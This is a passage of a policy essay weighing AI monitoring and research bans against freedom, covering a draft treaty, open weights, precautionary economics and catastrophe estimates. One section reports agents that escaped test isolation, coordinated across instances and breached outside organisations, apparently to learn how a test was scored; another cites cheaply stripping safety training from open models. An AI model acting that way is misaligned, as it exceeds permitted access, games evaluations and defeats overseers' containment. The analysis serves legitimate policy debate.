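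The draft's list of approved techniques could also restrict what researchers try, and they would need clearance even for small changes during training. A new method might look unimpressive below 10^22 FLOP but work well at a larger scale, and its inventor could not legally find out unless officials first added it to the list.

### The ban on better algorithms

The MIRI draft's research ban would affect people who never use a large cluster. Scher and colleagues write that it covers "only research that would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification, but in their commentary they say it would have to cover all research that *might* make AI more capable or cheaper to train. They also leave room to add other fields that seem likely to lead to superintelligence, including connectomics, the mapping of connections between brain cells. A neuroscientist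 mapping a mouse's brain couldn't be sure that her work would stay legal.

Even the narrower wording is vague. It restricts methods that would "significantly" increase a model's capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed, but gives no numbers. Suppose a hospital researcher finds a way to train a diagnostic model on half as many scans. The draft encourages medical AI, but if her method also works on language models, it is the kind of progress the treaty exists to prevent, and she may not know whether it works on them until someone tries.

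A numerical limit would be clearer. The treaty could ban only methods that cut training computation by more than a certain factor on a standard test. But researchers would have to invent and test a method to find out that it was illegal. The draft calls for governments to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. It also creates an office to answer researchers' questions about what is allowed, but sets no deadline for answers.

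Enforcement would be more intrusive the more people officials had to watch. Scher and colleagues think that probably only a few hundred people are critical to frontier AI development, though about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences and millions more have some technical knowledge of AI. Officials could manage the draft's interviews and job tracking for a few hundred people. Covering all the conference attendees would require a large bureaucracy, and watching the millions with some technical knowledge would be impossible.

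Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by restricting publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Penalties could be severe, and in a footnote they suggest exploring whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence might count as a crime against humanity. They also consider paying researchers to do something else. The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, is a precedent. Paying researchers to change fields would be kinder than prosecuting them and less damaging to free speech.

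Restrictions that began with publication would stop the most visible research first and secret research last. A ban on papers would not restrict a government laboratory that never publishes. Even so, it could slow progress, because researchers build on one another's results. A participant in an online discussion with the AI Futures Project gives the example of the transformer, which Google researchers described in a public paper and OpenAI and Anthropic then used as the basis of their models.

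The ban could also obstruct safety research. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed how to train an AI system from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They wanted AI to pursue goals that are hard to write down, which is a safety problem. The technique later made ChatGPT much more useful and helped start the current AI race. A cautious official might well have prohibited the research.

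The draft allows exceptions to the training caps for safety evaluations, but its list of encouraged research mentions medicine, climate and robotics and leaves out AI alignment. This omission is serious because Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had a record of success. An explicit exemption would help, but it would give companies a reason to label their ordinary work as safety research, so officials would have to judge each project by what it could do rather than by its label.

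How much this matters depends on what kind of safety research will succeed. The same participant puts more hope in theoretical work that needs almost no computing power, and would happily see the large laboratories close. But if researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by experimenting on it, a ban that stops dangerous models will also stop some of the experiments needed to make them safe.

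### What happened when governments tried secrecy

Since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, American law has treated all data on how to manufacture atomic weapons as secret unless officials release it, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Scher and colleagues cite this rule as a precedent for their research ban, but note that courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional.

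In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The US government sued to stop it, and Judge Robert Warren blocked the article. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would infringe important rights, but a mistaken ruling in its favour might contribute to nuclear annihilation, after which "the right to publish becomes moot."

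This is almost exactly the argument for AI monitoring, that irreversible harm should be prevented even if doing so restricts freedom. But the order didn't keep the information secret. That September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of it. The government dropped the case, *The Progressive* published Morland's article, and no higher court decided who had been right.

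There is no good public evidence that the article helped any country to build a hydrogen bomb. Anyone who read it would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium, large factories and skilled engineers. This favours controlling chips rather than ideas. But the comparison is imperfect, because knowing how a bomb works doesn't reduce the plutonium it needs, while a better algorithm can greatly reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model.

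The encryption case went better for researchers. In the early 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States*. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained speech because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines, and gave applicants no adequate right to go to court.

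The ruling for Bernstein stopped counting as precedent when the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, the rehearing never happened, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it wouldn't enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that ruling still stands.

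If American courts followed the reasoning in *Bernstein*, they would probably strike down a law that copied the MIRI draft's research rules, because officials could redraw the boundary of prohibited research whenever conditions changed and the draft provides no appeal to a court. Congress could add deadlines and judicial review, but it would be much harder to make a ban on publishing or teaching mathematics lawful. A cap on training is more likely to survive a legal challenge because it regulates what people do with machines. It is less certain how courts would treat restrictions on model weights, since a file of billions of numbers that nobody can read does little to express ideas.

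### Open-weight models

Open weights matter most to researchers who can't train large models themselves. An academic with four chips can study how a published model represents information and change it to see what happens, but can't do this with a model that its owner offers only as an online service. A ban on releasing weights would therefore make universities more dependent on the companies they are supposed to check.

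The danger of releasing a model openly is that the developer can't take it back and other people can remove its safeguards. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) needed one graphics processor and less than $200 to undo the safety training of several open models, including the largest version of Meta's Llama 2. A company that offers a model online can block a dangerous customer or fix a fault, but neither helps once people have their own copies.

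*Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open models catch up with the best closed ones within a few months, and recommends releasing models at different tiers of openness instead of treating openness as all or nothing. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expected in 2026 that open models would match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos within six to twelve months if trends held. He reports that the American government temporarily banned Fable because it feared that hackers or terrorists would use it, and lifted the ban when Anthropic promised more safeguards. The developer of an equally capable open model could not offer comparable safeguards.

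These are estimates of a trend, and a model can match another on general tests without being as good at hacking. They still suggest governments have perhaps a year between seeing a dangerous ability in a closed model and finding it in one that anyone can download. A year is long enough to fix some software, but not to prepare for every kind of attack.

The argument from irreversibility is quite strong for open models, because a government can reverse a mistaken delay but can't recall the copies once it has allowed a release. However, this supports restricting only models that testing shows are more dangerous than those already public. Most new open models add little to what a criminal can already download, so the argument doesn't justify banning them all.

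The AI Futures Project's Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom, although he suspects that few companies would give away models that cost $10 billion to train. One of the plan's authors, replying to a critic on the AI Futures Project's behalf, wrote that the plan "would still work OK without the open-weights ban". He was answering quickly and informally, but the concession is important because the ban fails the necessity test if the plan works without it.

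### Publishing the methods but keeping the weights

To compensate, Plan A would require companies to publish nearly everything else, including their algorithms, code and experiments. Anyone could also buy computing time inside the research data centres and experiment on the newest models with the same access as the companies' own staff, though the weights would stay inside. Universities would have far more access than they have now, provided somebody paid for it, since most academics have no money to rent computing power.

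Publication is also meant to spread power. Any company with enough chips could use the published methods to train a comparable model, and the plan predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander fears, however, that a government might adopt the ban on open weights but neglect to publish the algorithms, leaving the public with the plan's drawbacks and few of its benefits.

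Ajeya Cotra makes the best case for publication from experience. She works at METR, which tests AI systems, and ran its study of the risk that leading companies could lose control of their models. Her team had to show the companies in advance how each question related to that risk. They could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but they couldn't ask for a full description of how a company trained its models. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could black out anything. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence.

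Cotra argues that full transparency would let scientists find problems they hadn't thought to ask about. It would also make rules easier to enforce, she says, because researchers at rival companies would notice violations and have a strong incentive to report them. Outsiders would be more likely to discover that a company had secretly trained a model to serve the company's interests. She accepts that governments would have to force very powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a weaker system based on outside auditors instead.

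Séb Krier objects that under Plan A an elite would decide which research was permissible. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that American and Chinese regulators would ban only "egregiously dangerous" directions, and that the evidence behind each decision would be public. In the plan's own story, however, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Regulators in the two countries disagree about the danger, their presidents threaten and yell at each other, and both governments ban the work. Scientists everywhere could read the evidence, but it is far from clear that it settled how dangerous the work was.

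Secret projects can read published algorithms too, which would let them do more with their hidden chips. People could also use new methods to improve open-weight models already on their computers, and no later rule could recall those models.

The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak to hidden projects under full publication, 47 per cent if auditors filtered what left the laboratories, and 14 per cent if researchers had to live in the laboratories and couldn't communicate with the outside world. Suppose legal developers made their algorithms 100 times more efficient. If the percentages apply to progress measured in factors of ten, hidden projects would become about 22 times more efficient (100^0.67) under full publication, about nine times with filtering and about two times under the strictest rules. The forecasters say that they aren't security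 experts and that these are very rough guesses, but the differences are large enough to matter.

They still prefer publication because they worry more about governments regulating badly than about hidden projects. In the discussion of the plan, one author argued that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether a model is safe.

Outsiders most need to know how a model behaves, how its developer tested it, what the developer trained it to do, and why anyone thinks it is safe. They have less need to know how to make training cheaper. A treaty could also require companies to publish the first kind of information and let only vetted researchers see the second, with independent judges to stop officials from hiding embarrassing results.

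The two kinds overlap. Chinchilla corrected a scientific mistake, and the correction also showed how to train better models with the same number of chips. A government can't allow publication of all such corrections and still keep every efficient method secret. If it wants to halt AI for decades under a low compute cap, it will probably need to restrict some publication, because even a small leak could eventually defeat the cap. If it wants to supervise large developers for a few years, publication is the better choice, because the main danger is then a mistake by the developers or their regulators that outsiders can't see.

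## Why irreversible harm is given extra weight

When Judge Warren blocked *The Progressive*'s article about the hydrogen bomb, he compared two possible mistakes and thought the permanent one was worse. Premise 4 generalizes his reasoning into a rule that preventing irreversible harm takes priority over avoiding reversible costs. Whether this is a good rule depends on what "irreversible" means. It applies to AI only if uncontrolled development carries a real chance of irreversible catastrophe, as premise 1 claims.

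### What makes a harm irreversible

A harm is irreversible if people can't restore what was lost, or can do so only at enormous cost or after a very long time. Irreversibility is therefore partly a matter of degree, and the loss of a forest, which people can replant, is less irreversible than a death. A useful definition has to be this narrow because, in one sense, every loss is irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back.

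Whether a harm is irreversible is a separate question from how large it is. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but hardly matters. The Great Depression was a disaster, but world output mostly recovered within a few years. Human extinction would be both enormous and permanent. Sunstein thinks a permanent change justifies expensive precautions only if it is harmful and reasonably large.

Permanence often matters only because it makes a harm bigger. Pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill for a week, but any sensible estimate of the damage already includes that difference. A government that counted the full loss from extinction, then gave it extra weight because extinction is permanent, would be counting the permanence twice.

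Sunstein gives two better reasons for treating irreversible harm as special. One is that some losses are unique. People who mourn an extinct species don't think money or a different species would make up for it. Humanity is surely unique in this way, but a government can't work out from that how much to sacrifice to protect it. Money can't make up for lost political freedom either, so uniqueness alone can't be used to decide between protecting humanity and protecting political freedom.

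The other reason is that an irreversible harm takes away later choices. This reason can be made precise, and it is the best support for premise 4.

### The value of being able to change course

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the argument in the case of wild land. As Sunstein retells it, the authorities must decide whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it, without yet knowing how much future visitors will value it. If they keep the forest and later learn that few people care about it, they can still sell the timber, but if they clear it, they can't restore it on learning that people would have treasured it. Keeping the forest lets them use what they learn, so that choice deserves some extra weight even if the expected benefits are otherwise equal.

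Economists call this credit *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974), which appeared the same year. It doesn't depend on anyone being unusually afraid of risk. In a later paper that Sunstein quotes, Fisher listed three conditions for it:

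- The future costs and benefits are uncertain.
- People can expect to learn more as time passes.
- At least one of the choices is irreversible.

The argument for giving irreversible harm extra weight seems to apply to AI, because nobody knows how dangerous advanced systems will be, researchers are studying the question, and extinction is irreversible. If a government can cancel a monitoring regime, then monitoring, like leaving a forest uncut, keeps the choice open while people learn more.

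The second condition may not hold for AI. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whatever the authorities decided. Some information about AI will arrive only if somebody builds and tests more capable systems. A complete halt could therefore preserve the option to go ahead while cutting off much of the evidence about whether going ahead is safe. The argument from quasi-option value supports monitoring that lets supervised research continue more strongly than it supports a ban.

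*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to accept less in one period to get more in another.

### A model with ten periods

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much the ability to change course can be worth. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI development is dangerous. If it is, each period without monitoring brings a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe, which can happen only once and causes a loss of 100. Monitoring always prevents the catastrophe but causes a loss of 1 in each period it is used. There are ten periods, and after the first one everybody learns whether AI development is dangerous.

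| Policy | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never monitor | 0.1 × (1 − 0.7^10) × 100 | 9.7 |
| Always monitor | 10 × 1 | 10 |
| Wait one period, then monitor only if the danger is real | (0.1 × 0.3 × 100) + (0.1 × 0.7 × 9) | 3.6 |
| Monitor now, then stop if the danger isn't real | 1 + (0.1 × 9) | 1.9 |

In the first row, the chance of surviving ten dangerous periods is 0.7^10, or less than 3 per cent. In the third row, the expected loss from a catastrophe in the first period is 3, and the remaining 0.6 is the expected cost of monitoring for the other nine periods. Monitoring is needed in those periods only if the danger is real and the catastrophe hasn't already happened.

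If learning were impossible, never monitoring would be slightly better than always monitoring, by 0.3. If learning is possible, monitoring first is better than waiting by 1.7. Learning therefore shifts the comparison by 2 in favour of monitoring, and this shift is monitoring's quasi-option value.

The whole advantage comes from being able to stop. "Always monitor" and "monitor now, then stop" are identical in the first period and equally safe, but the second avoids nine periods of unnecessary monitoring in the 90 per cent of cases where the danger turns out not to be real, an expected saving of 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. Without the option to stop, monitoring would cost 10 and waiting would be much better.

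A government might be unsure whether it could stop monitoring. If *q* is the chance that an unnecessary regime would continue anyway, the expected loss from monitoring first is 1.9 + 8.1*q*. This exceeds the loss from waiting when *q* is above about 21 per cent, so in this model a one in four chance of getting stuck with the regime would reverse the recommendation, even if the regime never became more oppressive than it was at the start.

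Other assumptions in the model also favor monitoring. If monitoring only halved the chance of catastrophe in each period, waiting would be slightly better, with a loss of 8.7 against 9.5 for monitoring first, because a real danger would probably get past such weak monitoring sooner or later and protecting the first period would gain little. The assumption that everyone learns the truth after one period is also very optimistic. If that took five periods, monitoring first would still be better, but its loss would be 5.5 instead of 1.9.

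### Sunstein's precautionary principles

Lawyers had a rule for dangers of this kind before anyone applied it to AI. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A version from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin goes further by creating a duty to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes it as saying that precautionary measures "should be taken" whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment.

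In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein rejects the strongest versions of the precautionary principle and defends two narrower ones. He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later. This turns quasi-option value into a rule for governments. How much they should pay depends on the circumstances.

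His other principle recommends precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. He gives three reasons in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). People sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss should count, even after allowing for its low probability. Politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs but bring benefits only long after they have left office. And in some cases nobody can assign a probability, so expected losses can't be calculated.

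These reasons all apply to AI. Together they support early, fairly cheap measures such as a registry of large clusters, but not premise 4 as an absolute rule, because Sunstein always considers a precaution's costs and the new dangers it creates.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that world, banning physics research wouldn't keep the secret for long, and trying to confiscate all the glass would be hopeless.

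According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes or solve global problems that touch on national security. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom doesn't claim to know whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

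He defines devastation more broadly than irreversible harm, as any event that kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Humanity might eventually recover from either. The paper is therefore mostly about the size of a disaster, and anyone who uses its argument to support premise 4 has to show separately that an AI catastrophe would be permanent.

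For now, building dangerous AI takes scarce materials, as building a real nuclear weapon does. Bostrom, who imagines a nuclear weapon that could be made from glass and a battery, thinks restricting materials works well against some threats but fails once the ingredients are everywhere. He would also discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, since a cheaper or smaller process would remove an important barrier to making bombs. The MIRI draft treaty restricts research on efficient algorithms for much the same reason.

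Bostrom also explains that a government might need to act before it can see the danger clearly, because negotiating a treaty and building a system to enforce it would take years, while the warning might come only days ahead. After decades under the threat of nuclear war, governments have achieved only limited disarmament. He therefore suggests that governments may need to develop the capacity for intrusive surveillance in advance, without using it fully.

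The surveillance he has in mind for the worst cases goes far beyond counting chips. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI systems report suspicious behaviour to human officers. He doesn't recommend building this. He says his argument gives governments a *pro tanto* reason, one that other considerations could outweigh, to strengthen surveillance and global governance. He says almost nothing about those other considerations, though he accepts that a surveillance system creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" even if its builders have good intentions.

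The astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests two milder responses in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. Researchers could map possible technologies in advance to identify the dangerous ones, and governments could then concentrate on those. This would be very useful if it worked, but it is hard to apply to AI because developers often can't predict what a model can do until they have trained it.

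He also suggests opposing totalitarianism, because it helps create people who want to destroy civilisation. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. If he is right, a repressive surveillance system could increase the danger it was meant to contain. A novel is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible and gives a good reason to prefer monitoring machines to monitoring people.

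Other critics object that there are often defences against dangerous technologies. Better vaccines and masks could protect people from an engineered virus without surveillance, and faster progress might produce such defences sooner. This objection is strong where a defence exists, but people must also deploy the defence widely before the harm occurs. Nobody has shown what would work against a superintelligent system that had already escaped control.

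### How likely is a catastrophe?

Premise 1 requires only a real chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded.

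Estimates from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute were lower. AI experts gave a median 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 0.38 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the experts gave 12 per cent and the superforecasters about 2 per cent. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods.

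None of these groups is an ideal judge. Only about 15 per cent of the invited researchers took the survey, and people who build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years. In the same tournament, they gave about a 2 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. That mistake concerned AI's progress rather than its danger, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on their low figure.

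The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that experts disagree widely about the likelihood of losing control of AI. It also says that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause such a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without supervision.

Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. In July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

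These incidents make premise 1 more plausible. Large numbers of agents got past the limits their developers had set, without anyone telling them to attack those targets. But the agents weren't trying to take over the world, people regained control, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The incidents are much better evidence that companies can fail to contain their systems than that such a failure would be permanent.

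In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), one of the most careful sceptical cases, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that businesses and governments adopt new technology slowly, which gives institutions time to adapt, and that a capable system doesn't automatically gain power over the world. They would use familiar safeguards, such as audits and limits on what a system can access, and make society more resilient to accidents. The Hugging Face attack is a problem for this view because the safeguards failed. They could fairly reply that it shows the need for better isolation, which engineers know how to provide.

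Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, since there are no past AI extinctions to count and no tested theory to calculate from. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to claims to know that the risk is 10 per cent and claims to know that it is negligible. Reasonable people can disagree about where the risk falls between a fraction of 1 per cent and near certainty, and most of that range counts as a real chance of extinction.

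### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

If extinction is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it could seem to outweigh any amount of lost freedom. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Pascal is almost sure the mugger is lying, but the promised reward is so large that the expected gain is still enormous.

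A weakness of the ten-period model is that its result depends heavily on the size of the assumed loss. With a loss of 100, monitoring is better than waiting only if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 3.7 per cent. With a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.3 per cent, and with a loss of a million, to about one in 300,000. Two people who agree about the probabilities could therefore still disagree about monitoring, because one of them gives far more weight to future generations who would never be born.

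The usual reply is that the estimates for AI aren't tiny. A risk of a few per cent is higher than most people would accept on an aeroplane, and nobody needs astronomical numbers to take it seriously. This reply works if the risk is that high, but not for someone who believes the superforecasters' lower estimates.

Anyone who counts remote possibilities in favour of monitoring also has to count them against it. A monitoring regime has some small chance of causing a war or a lasting tyranny, and these losses would be vast too. Governments could require some evidence of how a catastrophe would happen before they restrict anyone's freedom, and more evidence for more severe restrictions. This would be less elegant than multiplying probabilities by losses, but harder to abuse.

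### Delay also costs lives

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delay is also dangerous, whereas the argument for precaution usually treats waiting as safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, for whom refusing a risky operation is also dangerous.

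In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everybody at once. Launching increases their life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

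A delay that makes the launch safer can still be worthwhile. Roughly, waiting another year makes sense if that year's safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the share of people who would die during the year. With 40 years of life expectancy, that share is about 2.5 per cent. Suppose launching now carries a 50 per cent risk, and research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent, a proportional gain of 10 per cent, which is well above 2.5 per cent. After nine years the risk is down to 19 per cent, and another year would bring a proportional gain slightly below 2.5 per cent, so waiting would no longer be worthwhile.

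Bostrom's own results are similar, and most of the best delays last less than ten years. They are longer if the initial risk is very high and research is slow. If the risk is extreme and research achieves nothing, the best choice in the model is never to launch. Under many assumptions, he favours developing highly capable AI quickly, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

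In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the push to accelerate AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The most serious objection to the model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it counts only people who are already alive, though extinction would also prevent later generations from existing. Bostrom says he leaves future generations for other work, and he stresses in an online preface to the paper that finding the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors.

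In the model, Bostrom also assumes that curing old age requires superintelligence, and he accepts that if medicine could greatly extend lives without it, the best launch date could be much later. A higher average life expectancy doesn't make the gamble fair, either. A dying person might accept a 30 per cent risk for a chance of living longer, but a healthy teenager has much more to lose, and a launch would impose the same risk on both.

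Even so, the objection exposes a gap in premise 3, which describes the harms of monitoring as political and reversible. If a regime delays a cure, the resulting deaths are irreversible. This is a serious problem for a decades-long halt, but a much smaller one for monitoring that only checks what developers are doing, or for a pause of a few years, which governments would probably need monitoring to enforce.

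### Precaution on both sides

Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) calls a strong precautionary principle "literally paralyzing" because doing nothing can also be dangerous, so the principle can rule out strict regulation, inaction and everything in between. His later example is climate change, where cutting fossil fuel use prevents one irreversible harm but may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. Money spent on new power stations also can't be recovered. Economists therefore disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to spend more or less on cutting emissions for now.

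The same problem arises with AI. Supporters of a halt want to prevent a permanent loss of control to machines. Supporters of an American national project fear that slowing down would let China build superintelligence first, which might lead to a permanent dictatorship. Each side can say that the outcome it fears is irreversible and that the harms the other side warns of are bearable.

Sunstein proposes comparing the likelihood and size of the losses on every side, which is sensible but reduces the role of premise 4. The premise is a clear guide only when one option is irreversible and the other isn't. In other cases, a government could still look for measures that keep several options open. For example, a registry of large clusters would help with a later halt, while leaving the United States able to race China if talks failed.

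### Rights and expected losses

Some critics reject this kind of calculation altogether. Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" over arguments about the general welfare. Robert Nozick argued that they limit what anyone may do to a person, however good the results. On this view, a government that silences a scientist wrongs her even if censoring her work has a much lower expected loss than publishing it.

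Rights theorists usually allow some exceptions for disasters. Nozick left open whether rights may be violated to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". The harder question is whether a *chance* of disaster is enough to justify an exception, and how large it must be. If any chance were enough, rights would give no protection against a nervous government, but if certainty were required, a government could never act in time.

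People also have a right not to be killed, and a company that exposes everybody to a serious risk of death without asking them may be violating it. Stopping that company wouldn't sacrifice one person's rights for other people's convenience. This is a strong argument for restricting the developer who creates the danger, but a much weaker one for restricting a student who writes about algorithms or a hospital that rents chips in the same building.

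International law offers a workable compromise. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a government may suspend some rights, including freedom of expression, during a declared public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend freedom of thought. By that standard, officials could inspect data centres, and in a real emergency they might temporarily stop people from publishing a dangerous method, but they could not punish anyone for thinking about it.

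## Whether the political costs can be reversed

People accept emergency powers more readily if they expect the powers to end with the emergency. Governments could end some of the political costs of monitoring AI chips by repealing the rules if the danger turned out to be small. Premise 3 extends this to all the political costs, but some could outlast the rules, and the worst of these, a permanent tyranny, would be as irreversible as the catastrophe itself.

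### What a repeal would undo

Fees, paperwork and licensing delays stop as soon as the law no longer requires them, though companies don't get back the time and money they have already spent. Scott Alexander thinks most of the burden of Plan A would be of this kind. In Astral Codex Ten, he guesses that the plan would raise chip prices by a few per cent and move the AI chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation.

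Abolishing the agency that runs the regime would be harder. Its inspectors would know more about the danger than almost anyone else, but their jobs would depend on others continuing to believe in that danger. Makers of monitoring equipment would lose their main customer if the regime were repealed. Large AI developers might also want to keep a licensing system that they could afford and new competitors couldn't.

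Bans on research do damage that takes much longer to repair. In 1948 the Soviet government endorsed the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and universities stopped teaching the subject. Biologists could return to it after Lysenko's fall in the mid-1960s, but by then they were nearly two decades behind. An AI treaty would probably be far gentler than the Soviet campaign, which also imprisoned geneticists. But students would still choose other subjects and experienced researchers would retire, so a government that lifted a 20-year ban would find few people who knew the field. Some supporters of a halt would welcome this loss of expertise, but it would become a problem for them if they needed those people to work on alignment.

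Hardware can outlast the law too. If every chip contains a circuit that lets an outside party stop it, repealing the treaty doesn't remove the circuit or destroy the keys. Where chips need regular licence renewals, closing the licensing office would make them slow down or stop, so the office would first have to issue permanent licences. The circuits would then go out of use over several years as owners replaced their chips, provided manufacturers left the circuits out of new ones.

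A determined government could eventually reverse all of this. Under lock-in, nobody who wanted to reverse it would have the power to.

### The ratchet effect

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, is the best-known account of how temporary powers become permanent. As Econlib summarises it, the American federal government taxed, spent and regulated more during the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. It gave up much of its new power after each crisis but never all of it, a pattern Higgs called a "ratchet effect".

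Econlib's *Government Growth* explains that wartime powers survived in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, which helped government grow in peacetime. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* attributes this ratchet to opportunists inside and outside government, who pursue their own objectives at each stage of a crisis. After an AI disaster, a police agency that had long wanted access to private messages could ask for it as part of a law on chip monitoring.

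The theory explains only some of the growth of government. According to the Independent Institute, the American government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, by conventional measures. But Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, developed an even larger state relative to its economy, probably because voters wanted pensions and health care. A policy that survives because people like it isn't irreversible, so to show that monitoring would be irreversible, critics need cases where people wanted to end a government power and couldn't.

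### Powers that ended and powers that stayed

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations with a secret court's approval. From 2006 the government used it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. The section had an expiry date, but Congress kept extending it, and the public knew almost nothing about the phone programme until Edward Snowden leaked a court order in 2013. A federal oversight board then found no threat to the United States where the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let Section 215 lapse in March 2020.

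The power was reversible, but it took nine years and a leak to end a programme that had achieved little. An expiry date does little to protect voters from a programme they don't know about.

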